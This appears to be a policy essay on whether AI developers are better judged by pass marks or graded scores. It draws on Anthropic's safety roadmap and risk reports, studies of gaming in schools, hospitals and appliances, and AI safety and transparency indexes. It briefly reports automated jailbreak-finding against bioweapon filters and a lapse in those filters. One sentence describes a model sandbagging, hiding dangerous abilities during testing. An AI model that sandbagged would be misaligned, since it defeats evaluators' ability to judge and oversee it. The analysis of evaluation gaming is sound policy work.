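The table shows the Roadmap's record so far, combining the updates that Anthropic (2026) posts on the Roadmap page with the original wording in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

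| Goal | First target date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; decided against a follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Plan a small research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September; "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
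| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution (its published principles) | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with less adversarial testing than intended |
| Build an internal jailbreak-finding method that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The last goal has the clearest test. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find jailbreaks for its biological weapons filters. It gave an automated system the same eight questions, ran it against three generations of filters, and compared each result with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching this goal, so it had not chosen an easy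 one to guarantee success.

Anthropic's handling of its goal on Claude's constitution shows the weakness of self-grading. The company admitted that part of the work had fallen short, but it "retired" the goal 18 days after the deadline and has not described that or any other goal as missed.

Another goal, due in July 2027, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Anthropic introduces it by explaining that security depends on the weakest link. Since thieves need only one way in, that seems to call for completing every item on the list, or at least all the most important ones.

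### Later versions and outside reviews

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report. In May it changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons from a model that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models might already give dangerous groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

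The new definition may describe the danger better. But Karnofsky had blamed the threat of a pause for distorting such judgments, and Anthropic was still raising thresholds that its models were close to reaching after that threat had gone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects frontier companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a threshold as crossed if a model seems dangerous. He would prefer them to keep to the original threshold even when that seems unnecessary, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

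Outside reviewers have found errors that self-grading missed. In May, METR (2026), which had helped to invent the kind of policy Anthropic uses, reviewed Anthropic's argument in its February Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It still considered the argument inadequate in an updated review that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections.

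Worse, according to the August report, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged 133 million messages and replies with the models. An AI-assisted search followed by human review found no clear misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its February rating of the risk its models had posed from "very low" to "low", and warned that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

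This weakens Karnofsky's main success story, which he told while the gap was still open. Anthropic had concentrated on the filters to meet the ASL-3 target, but nobody had noticed that a large group of users could avoid them. But the disclosure supports his case for Risk Reports. Under the old policy, the same admission would have raised the question whether Anthropic had failed its own standard and should have paused. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. The Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

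The grey zone has probably widened too. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had built a stronger model, "Model 2", for internal use only. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident than before in its risk assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, so at least one rival was still willing to delay a model over an unresolved danger.

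On 30 November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model so that researchers could develop new protections. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors therefore don't seem to punish every pause, although six weeks is short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought ASL-4 might require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An outsider can't tell from this how much progress would be enough.

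## Which method is harder to game?

A pass mark gives a company just below the line a strong incentive to manipulate its result and gives other companies none, while a graded score gives every company a small incentive. Evidence from schools, hospitals and appliances suggests that the format matters less than who does the measuring.

### Where manipulation pays

Suppose a company can add *m* points to its score without making anything safer, at a cost of *m*² million dollars. The cost rises faster than the points because the company uses the easiest tricks first. If a pass is worth $100 million, a company that is *g* points short will manipulate its result when *g*² is less than 100, which means when it is less than 10 points short.

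Now suppose the assessor publishes a score out of 100 instead, and each point is worth $1 million. A company will add points until the next bit of manipulation costs more than it earns, which happens at 2*m* = 1, or half a point. If honest scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the pass mark is 60, the two methods compare like this:

| | Pass mark | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that manipulate | One in ten | All |
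| Average inflation among those companies | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Average inflation across all companies | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Result | One company in ten passes undeservedly | Everyone moves up, and the ranking stays the same |

The total amount of manipulation is the same under both methods, but a pass mark concentrates it among companies that can use it to turn a fail into a pass. The graded score looks better in this comparison only because every company finds manipulation equally easy. In practice, a company with a large policy department could probably add points more easily than a small rival and overtake it.

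Some items on a scorecard also take less work than others, so companies do those first. Publishing a whistleblowing policy takes a few weeks of lawyers' time, while protecting a model from state-backed thieves might take years. If both earn the same number of points, a company will publish the policy first.

### Effort follows the points

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, and the popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control.

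*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains one way this happens. It opens with the example of a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

In a simple version of their model, a teacher divides attention between two tasks. The teacher earns *a*₁ for each unit of attention to the first task and *a*₂ for each unit of attention to the second, and the personal cost *C* depends only on the total. The teacher therefore chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

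*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

An extra hour of work is equally burdensome to the teacher whichever task it goes to, so the teacher will work on both only if *a*₁ equals *a*₂. If nobody can measure the second task, *a*₂ is zero and all the paid effort goes to the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure one task well. The case for a bonus weakens as the other tasks become harder to measure.

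Some safety work is easier to measure than the rest. An outsider can count how many harmful requests a model refuses, but can't easily count how often an engineer notices a danger that nobody had thought of. Under a graded score, a company can always earn more points by doing more of the work that is easy to count. With a pass mark, that incentive ends once the company has passed. This leaves time for the safety work that is harder to count, though the company may spend that time on its products instead.

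Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe how an employer who can't measure a task can restrict the activities that compete with it instead of rewarding the task itself. For example, a firm can forbid its sales staff to sell other companies' products. A rule against releasing a model before outsiders have tested it works in a similar way, because nobody has to measure how cautious the company is.

### Refrigerators and exam papers

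Energy Star, the US government's voluntary label for efficient products, is a long-running pass mark. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) examined the full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States between 2003 and 2010. At first, a refrigerator had to use 10% less electricity than the federal maximum to earn the label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised this to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2008. Each time, manufacturers redesigned their ranges so that most models just met either the federal maximum or the Energy Star requirement. They offered few models that used much less electricity than the label required, except when a stricter requirement was coming.

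If the manufacturer's figures are right, a refrigerator that just meets the 20% requirement uses a fifth less electricity than the law allows, so bunching of this kind isn't necessarily gaming. But Houde also describes behavior that is closer to gaming. The requirement depended on a refrigerator's size, its freezer position and whether it had an ice maker, so a manufacturer could qualify partly by changing those features. Houde also mentions that manufacturers may have held back better technology so that the EPA would set a less demanding requirement.

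For most of Energy Star's history, manufacturers certified their own products by sending the EPA a list. In 2010, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained the label for 15 fictitious products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The EPA then began to require independent testing for some products.

Teachers in New York raised students' exam scores to get them over a pass mark. During the 2000s, students needed at least 55 or 65 out of 100 on Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate, depending on the diploma and when they had started high school. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. If they had marked honestly, the number of students at each score would have formed a fairly smooth curve. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found too few scores just below the cut-offs and too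 many just above. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers in New York City inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all the tests.

The spikes seem to be larger at scores where more is at stake. Dee and colleagues also saw a little manipulation around 75 and 85, scores that only some colleges and schools used. But the teachers don't seem to have acted mainly for their own benefit. Performance pay and the system for judging schools couldn't explain the pattern, and Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to help students avoid the consequences of failing. A sympathetic auditor might likewise want to help a generally careful AI company that missed a standard by one point.

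An inflated score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues suggest that some students who should have failed moved on without learning the basics.

### Nursing homes and heart surgeons

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars. In the system that Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) studied in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, government-certified inspectors set a home's initial rating. The home then reported its own figures on staffing and quality of care. It gained a star for each area in which its figures earned five stars, and lost one for each area in which they earned only one star. A home that inspectors considered average could therefore rise from three stars to five on its self-reported figures.

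Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%, while inspection ratings stayed flat. This contrast does little to prove gaming. According to the trade publication Chief Healthcare Executive, inspection stars are relative and only the top 10% of homes in each state can get five, so inspection ratings would have stayed flat even if every home had improved.

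Complaints are better evidence. Han and colleagues studied 1,219 Californian homes. Those with five stars overall averaged 2.4 complaints if inspectors had also given them five stars, but 4.1 if inspectors had given them three. Homes that went from three stars to five had only slightly fewer complaints than homes that stayed at three. Some of the reported improvement was probably real, though, because homes with four inspection stars that rose to five had significantly fewer complaints than those that didn't rise.

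Han and colleagues then used the homes that looked honest to predict the highest rating each of the others could plausibly earn. Of 3,033 suspect yearly records, 184 (6%) exceeded the predicted maximum, and 379 (12.5%) did on a looser test. Chief Healthcare Executive gives a range of 6% to 8.5% for the journal version, *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018). Nobody caught these homes falsifying anything, and a home could exceed its predicted maximum because it was unusually good in a way the model didn't account for.

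The working paper's figures come to between 4% and 9% of all 4,378 records, close to the 6% of all tests in New York. The two studies measured different things in different ways, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it doesn't support the idea that people cheat much less when the result is a score on a scale.

Heart surgeons could raise their scores without falsifying anything by choosing healthier patients. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that the databases don't record. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in those two states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994, using their hospital care in the previous year as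 a measure of illness. After publication began, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those in other states. Heart attack patients as a whole, whom surgeons could not select, showed no such change.

Surgeons in the two states performed more bypasses, but the extra operations all went to healthier patients. Heart attack patients became more likely to return to hospital with heart failure, and the sicker ones fared worst. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

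Other researchers had found that bypass patients in New York died less often after the report cards appeared, but they counted only people who had the operation, which left out anyone a surgeon had turned away. The report cards did some good, since more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least in the short run.

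### Points for promises

If a scorecard gives points for what AI developers say they will do, they can earn those points without falsifying anything. When AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, objected that it gave a lot of points for voluntary commitments. He thought nobody should trust these commitments because companies could easily break them.

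He also complained about the points for research. A company earned twice as many points for having someone work on "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) as for red-teaming (attacking its own model to find weaknesses). Outsiders can assess red-teaming, but a company could earn the oversight points without using the technique on its main models, and could easily describe work on making models more capable as oversight research.

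Later events support his view of promises. When Stelling and colleagues carried out their assessment, six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A scorecard that gave credit for the promise would have rewarded them along with the companies that kept it. The Future of Life Institute announced its winter 2025 index under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). By July 2026, Axios was reporting that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

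Still, a scorecard that ignored all promises would miss safeguards planned for models that don't exist yet. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, suggested giving a company credit if it had a safeguard in place or could show it was ready to add one. Another commenter thought readiness should never earn credit for security, where a company should have to show that its models are protected now. A promise is also worth more when a company can be penalized for breaking it. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, although this gives the developer a reason to promise less.

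The Future of Life Institute now bases a third of its overall score on two domains, safety frameworks and information sharing, in which much of the evidence is what companies write about themselves. xAI could raise its D for information sharing to a B- without changing any of its models. That would add about 0.28 points to its overall score, enough to turn its F into a D-.

Earning points through disclosure wouldn't be gaming if readers took the points as a measure of openness. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95 out of 100, while a group including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. The index is meant to measure disclosure, so IBM earned its score. Problems arise when an assessor averages disclosure with safety, or when readers mistake one for the other.

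### Changing the test, the model or the law

A company that sets its own pass mark can change it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI published its final framework in August without them. The order of events doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds, and the draft wasn't binding. But outsiders who had planned to judge xAI by those thresholds no longer could. Holden Karnofsky described pressure on Anthropic's staff to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed, which has the same effect and is harder to see.

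Companies can also choose which model to submit, much as surgeons chose their patients. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked around thirtieth when LMArena tested it. LMArena measures popularity, not safety, but companies could do the same on any safety test that lets them choose which version to submit. Testing only released models also misses any more dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

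Repeated attempts have a similar effect. In the earlier example, a company with a true score of 1.8 had a 9% chance of passing a mark of 2.0 because of measurement error. If it could take the test ten times with independent errors and report only the best result, its chance would rise to 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. On a graded scale, reporting the best of ten results would raise its score by about 0.23 points on average. An assessor can prevent this by requiring companies to register each attempt in advance and publish every result.

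Stelling and colleagues warn that an AI model might conceal a dangerous ability during testing, which researchers call "sandbagging". Its developer could then pass without acting dishonestly.

When a legislature sets the pass mark, companies can try to influence the law. This may have happened in New York, which dropped a ban on unreasonably risky deployment from its bill. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million behind it, announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the bill. The fund's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The announcement doesn't show that lobbying removed the ban, but companies have much more reason to fight a legal pass mark than a C+ from a nonprofit.

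### Who measures, and who checks

The best evidence on what stops gaming comes from two changes to the Regents exams. Until 2011, schools had to re-mark some maths and science papers that fell just short of the cut-off, which gave teachers a chance to find an extra point. The state ended the practice that year, and score inflation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the papers at a few central locations, and the inflation disappeared, even though students still had to reach a pass mark.

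The nursing home evidence supports the same conclusion. A single star rating combined inspectors' findings with the homes' own figures, and complaints matched the inspectors' findings much more closely. In both cases, who did the measuring made a large difference even though the format stayed the same.

Independent measurement didn't stop the surgeons, however. The states published the results, and a hospital can't easily hide a death, but surgeons could still choose their patients. The assessor therefore also needs control over what gets measured. For AI developers, that means an outside tester should choose which models to examine, including internal ones, and should be able to check that the version it receives is the one in use.

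By this standard, a pass mark that a company applies to itself is the easiest to game, since the company can change the line, the test or the verdict. Today's scorecards are somewhat harder to game because outsiders do the grading, but they still rely heavily on evidence from the companies. A licensing agency that ran its own tests would be harder to game than either, as would a graded score based on the same tests. Requiring an audit isn't enough because, as Stelling and colleagues note, a company can commit to one and then choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find anything.

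Audits also need penalties large enough to deter cheating. In Han and colleagues' data, homes with three stars made about $10.44 a day from each patient, and homes with five made $16.88. For an average home with 87 residents, the difference is about $200,000 a year, if the stars caused all of it. If auditors caught one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to make inflating a rating unprofitable. With the same chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter an AI developer only from false statements worth less than $100,000 to it.

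Assessors of AI developers will also lack the statistics that exposed New York's teachers. Dee and colleagues could see a spike at 65 because they had records for about 1.1 million students. With nine companies on a scorecard, two scores just above a cutoff could easily be due to chance, so an assessor would have to investigate each one.

### Should the criteria be secret?

Companies can't easily prepare for a test they haven't seen. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. The procedure was public and hardly varied, which made it easy to detect. Researchers had found the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

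Keeping a scoring rule secret only prevents gaming by people who don't know the rule. On the Regents exams, only the markers had the chart that converted correct answers into a final score, so students could hardly aim for exactly 65, but the markers used the chart to do so.

Publishing requirements gives companies time to meet them. The EPA usually announces a new Energy Star requirement a year in advance, and refrigerator manufacturers began to sell models that met it within the year of the announcement. An AI company likewise needs to know years ahead if it will have to protect its models from state-backed thieves. Secret criteria also make it hard for a company to challenge an unfair result, and easier for an assessor to favour a friend. Frequent changes to the criteria make scores from different years hard to compare, as with the transparency index, so Stelling and colleagues keep their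 method fixed.

An assessor can avoid most of these problems by publishing the requirement and keeping the questions secret, as schools do with exams. A regulator could announce that models must refuse 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, then write new requests for every test and mix in some published ones. If a model refused 99% of the published requests but only 80% of the new ones, its developer had probably trained it on the published ones. The gap of 19 percentage points would be a rough estimate of how much that training had inflated the result.

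Secrecy works less well for policies and organisation. A regulator can't sensibly keep secret whether a company needs an executive in charge of risk, but it can keep secret which of the company's claims it will check. If a company made 65 claims about its safety practices and five were false, an auditor who investigated ten at random would have a 58% chance of picking at least one false claim. With 20, the chance would be 85%.

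## Which method does more to make developers improve?

A graded score gives every developer some reason to improve. A pass mark gives a stronger reason to developers within reach of it and none to the rest. Which produces more improvement depends mainly on how far apart the developers are and how much they stand to gain or lose. So far, ratings have led AI companies to publish more about themselves, but there is little evidence that they have made the companies safer.

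### A small model of effort

Suppose a company can raise its score on the AI Safety Index, which runs from 0 to 4.3, by *d* points by spending *d*² billion dollars on real improvements rather than the manipulation described in the last section. A company that scores at least 2.0 passes, and a pass is worth $0.25 billion in extra business. A company below 2.0 will try to pass only if it is less than 0.5 points short, because raising its score by 0.5 points costs 0.5² billion dollars, or $0.25 billion.

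Suppose three companies score 0.5, 1.7 and 2.6, and the pass mark is 2.0. The company at 0.5 would have to spend $2.25 billion to win $0.25 billion, so it does nothing. The company at 1.7 spends $0.09 billion to reach 2.0, then stops. The company at 2.6 has already passed, so the pass mark gives it no reason to improve.

Now suppose there is no pass mark and each point is worth $0.5 billion. A company improves until the next small gain costs as much as it earns, which happens when 2*d* = 0.5, so every company rises by 0.25 points.

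| Reward or penalty | Company at 0.5 ends at | Company at 1.7 ends at | Company at 2.6 ends at | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass is worth $0.25 billion | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| A pass is worth $1 billion | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Failing leads to a ban that costs $4 billion | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Each point is worth $0.5 billion | 0.75 | 1.95 | 2.85 | 0.75 |
| Each point is worth $1.2 billion | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

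Quadrupling the prize makes no difference to these three companies, though it would persuade a company at 1.2 to try. A ban has a much larger effect because it forces the weakest company to improve by 1.5 points. If that company's AI business were worth less than $2.25 billion, it would close the business instead.

The ban and the most generous graded score produce the same total improvement, but the weakest company ends at 2.0 under the ban and 1.1 under the score. A graded score would have to make each point worth $3 billion to bring that company up to 2.0. The ban is therefore better if a catastrophe is most likely to come from the least careful company. If it is most likely to come from the company with the most powerful models, and that company already scores 2.6, the ban does nothing to improve that company.

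Measurement error makes companies aim a little above the pass mark. With the standard error of 0.15 assumed earlier, a company scoring 1.7 that wanted a $1 billion prize would aim for about 2.2, which would give it a 92% chance of passing.

The strength of the incentive matters as much as the format. A nonprofit can't decide how much a C+ matters to a developer, because that depends on how customers, employees and officials respond, while a government can set the penalty for failing as high as it likes. Comparing today's scorecards with a licence therefore means comparing a weak incentive with a strong one. A government could also tie money to a graded score, for example by charging a fee that falls as the score rises.

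### When a higher standard makes people give up

Costrell (1994), in *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, analysed a pass mark that many people face, the American high-school diploma. In his model, employers see only whether an applicant has a diploma, so a student does either just enough work to graduate or none at all. Each student has a highest standard they are willing to meet. Raising the standard makes the students who still graduate work harder, but some who would have met the old standard give up.

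Let *F*(*y*) be the share of students who won't meet a standard *y*, *f*(*y*) the density of students who are just willing to meet it, and *y*₀ the productivity of a student who makes no effort. A policymaker who wants the highest total income should choose the standard at which

1 − *F*(*y*) = *f*(*y*) × (*y* − *y*₀).

The left side is the gain from raising the standard slightly, since everyone who still graduates becomes slightly more productive. The right side is the loss from students who stop trying and fall all the way to *y*₀.

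A pass mark can make a developer improve more than graded scores would. Suppose customers will pay an AI company $0.5 billion for each point of improvement, and improving by *d* points costs the company *d*² billion dollars. If customers can see its exact score, the company will choose to improve by 0.25 points. If they can see only whether it has passed, and passing requires an improvement of *d* points, the company will comply as long as the payment of 0.5*d* covers the cost of *d*², which it does when *d* is no more than 0.5. A pass mark set at 0.5 points therefore produces twice as much improvement as exact scores.

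This works only if the companies are alike. Suppose they start from the same score but have different costs, so that the largest improvement each would make to pass is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a graded score, each company improves by half that much, for an average of 0.25. If passing requires an improvement of *d*, a share 1 − *d* of the companies make it, so the average is *d*(1 − *d*). The best pass mark, 0.5, also gives an average of 0.25, but half of the companies make no improvement. A pass mark of 0.2 or 0.8 gives only 0.16.

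Costrell reached a similar conclusion about schools. Pass-fail works better when students are nearly identical, but when they differ more realistically, average achievement is higher if employers have full information. The advantage of full information is greater when policymakers are egalitarian, because they lower the standard to help students who would otherwise give up. It is also greater when each district sets its own standard, because a district doesn't receive all the benefits of being strict. A state or country that sets its own pass mark for AI has the same problem, since it may lose business while people elsewhere get much of the extra safety.

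The comparison with students fails if a government can enforce a ban. A student who gives up still joins the workforce, but an AI company that gives up on a licence has to stop the activity it covers, which may reduce the risk. If the pass mark is voluntary, or the company can move abroad, giving up leaves the company as dangerous as before. Holden Karnofsky's complaint that Anthropic's ASL-4 target was too distant to motivate its staff fits the model's account of giving up.

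### Why a few broad grades might motivate more than exact scores

People who care about their rank may work harder when they can't see exact scores. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) showed mathematically in *Grading exams* that students who care mainly about beating their classmates often work hardest when the teacher gives only broad grades such as A, B and C.

An example with two AI companies shows why. The stronger company scores 75 if it coasts, and has an equal chance of 75 or 95 if it works hard. The weaker one scores 55 if it coasts, and has an equal chance of 55 or 65 if it works hard. If the assessor publishes exact scores, the stronger company always comes first, so neither can change its rank by working hard.

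Now suppose the assessor publishes only an A for 90 or more, a B for 60 to 89 and a C for anything lower. If both companies work hard, the weaker one ties with the stronger a quarter of the time, when both get a B. If the weaker one coasts, it never ties. The stronger company also has a reason to work, because coasting would raise the chance of a tie from a quarter to a half.

The top grade has to be hard to get, or the stronger company could keep it without trying to improve. Dubey and Geanakoplos found that, when students differ in ability, the best grading scheme gives fewer As than there are top students. They also found that fixed standards motivate students better than grading on a curve, provided the students' scores are independent.

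The AI Safety Index has fixed standards and gives no As, but it publishes scores to two decimal places beside the letters. Removing the decimals might make the companies compete harder, but readers could not then tell a narrow miss from a wide one. The result also supports several broad grades more than a single pass mark, because the stronger company in the example would pass without any effort if the only threshold were 60.

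### Schools in Chicago

Field evidence supports the prediction that a pass mark concentrates effort near the line. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law that took effect in 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. A school got no credit for helping a very weak pupil who still fell short or one who was already far above the line.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared Chicago pupils who took tests after this law, or after a similar local reform in 1996, with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The required score differed between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers had given more attention to pupils near whichever required score applied.

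A lower pass mark can help weaker students. Costrell cites a 1992 study by Jonathan Jacobson, which looked at American states that introduced minimum-competence tests for graduation. After the change, the weakest fifth of students did better and the middle three-fifths did worse.

A pass mark can lead an AI company to neglect its weakest area, much as it can lead a teacher to neglect the weakest pupils. If a regulator required a C in five of the six domains of the AI Safety Index, a company would work on the domains where it was close to a C and could ignore the one where it was furthest behind, which for most of the graded companies is existential safety. Requiring a C in every domain would remove that option, but some companies might then decide that they couldn't pass.

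### Restaurants in Los Angeles

For many years, the best-known evidence that published grades improve safety came from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card to display with the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California. They found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

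In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in illness, using more hospital records and adding data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grade cards appeared, so illness there would probably have fallen anyway. They found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

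This criticism is convincing, because a method that finds a benefit even where nobody introduced grade cards can't show that the cards caused the benefit elsewhere. The criticism doesn't apply to the rise in inspection scores, but inspectors may have become more lenient, as teachers did on New York's exams, once a restaurant could lose its A by a single point. Restaurant grades may still have improved hygiene a little, but they are no longer good evidence that publishing grades prevents harm.

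Neither the Chicago nor the Los Angeles study compared a pass mark with a graded score directly. The Chicago study shows where effort goes under a pass mark, and the dispute over Los Angeles is about whether publishing grades is better than publishing nothing.

### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers since October 2023. Stanford CRFM created it partly to encourage them to share more information.

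| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the evidence | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | All 14 submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 submitted reports; researchers compiled the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so the two sets of scores are fairly easy to compare. It found that all eight developers included in both editions had improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one.

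Much of this improvement came from asking companies for information. The average company revealed something new on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its first model card for its Jurassic-2 model during the process and disclosed the carbon emissions from building it. But some companies earned points just by clarifying that they employed no outside workers to produce training data. Companies also tended to disclose what was easiest. Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks, but only five had published an adequate evaluation of unintentional harm, and only four had published one of deliberate misuse.

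Companies that had received a bad score in 2023 averaged only one point more in 2024 than newcomers. The gap should have been larger if the bad scores had pushed them to improve. Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from an audit of facial recognition systems, which gave a much clearer result. In 2017 researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were far less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later all three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had audited before, had gaps about as large as the first three had in 2017.

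The 2023 edition may have had an effect even though the transparency scores of returning companies and newcomers differed only slightly. Newcomers could read it too. Three of the six newcomers also released their models' weights openly, compared with three of the eight returning companies, and open release usually goes with a higher score. Still, being asked for a report seems to have mattered more than a past grade.

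The improvement didn't last. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven got lower scores in 2025, including Meta (from 60 to 31), Mistral (from 55 to 18) and OpenAI (from 49 to 35). Much of the drop may come from changes to the test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were entirely new and only nine were unchanged. Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report, and the reports that researchers compiled scored about half as high as those companies submitted.

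But some companies became more secretive. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training. The researchers approached 23 companies, up from 19, but received half as many reports. One company said its team was too busy. The effort model leaves out the possibility that a company that expects little reward from a rating may stop helping the people who produce it.

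The two companies that improved, IBM (from 64 to 95) and Writer (from 56 to 72), sell mainly to other businesses. So does AI21 Labs, which came third. Business customers have more reason than ordinary users to ask how a supplier built its model. In 2024, some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they had taken part because customers asked about transparency. In the effort model, a point is worth more to IBM than to a company that sells chatbot subscriptions.

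Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers suspect that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one. If so, the companies treat a graded scale as if it had a pass mark near the bottom.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as disclosure. Its first edition, in December 2024, graded six companies.

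| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

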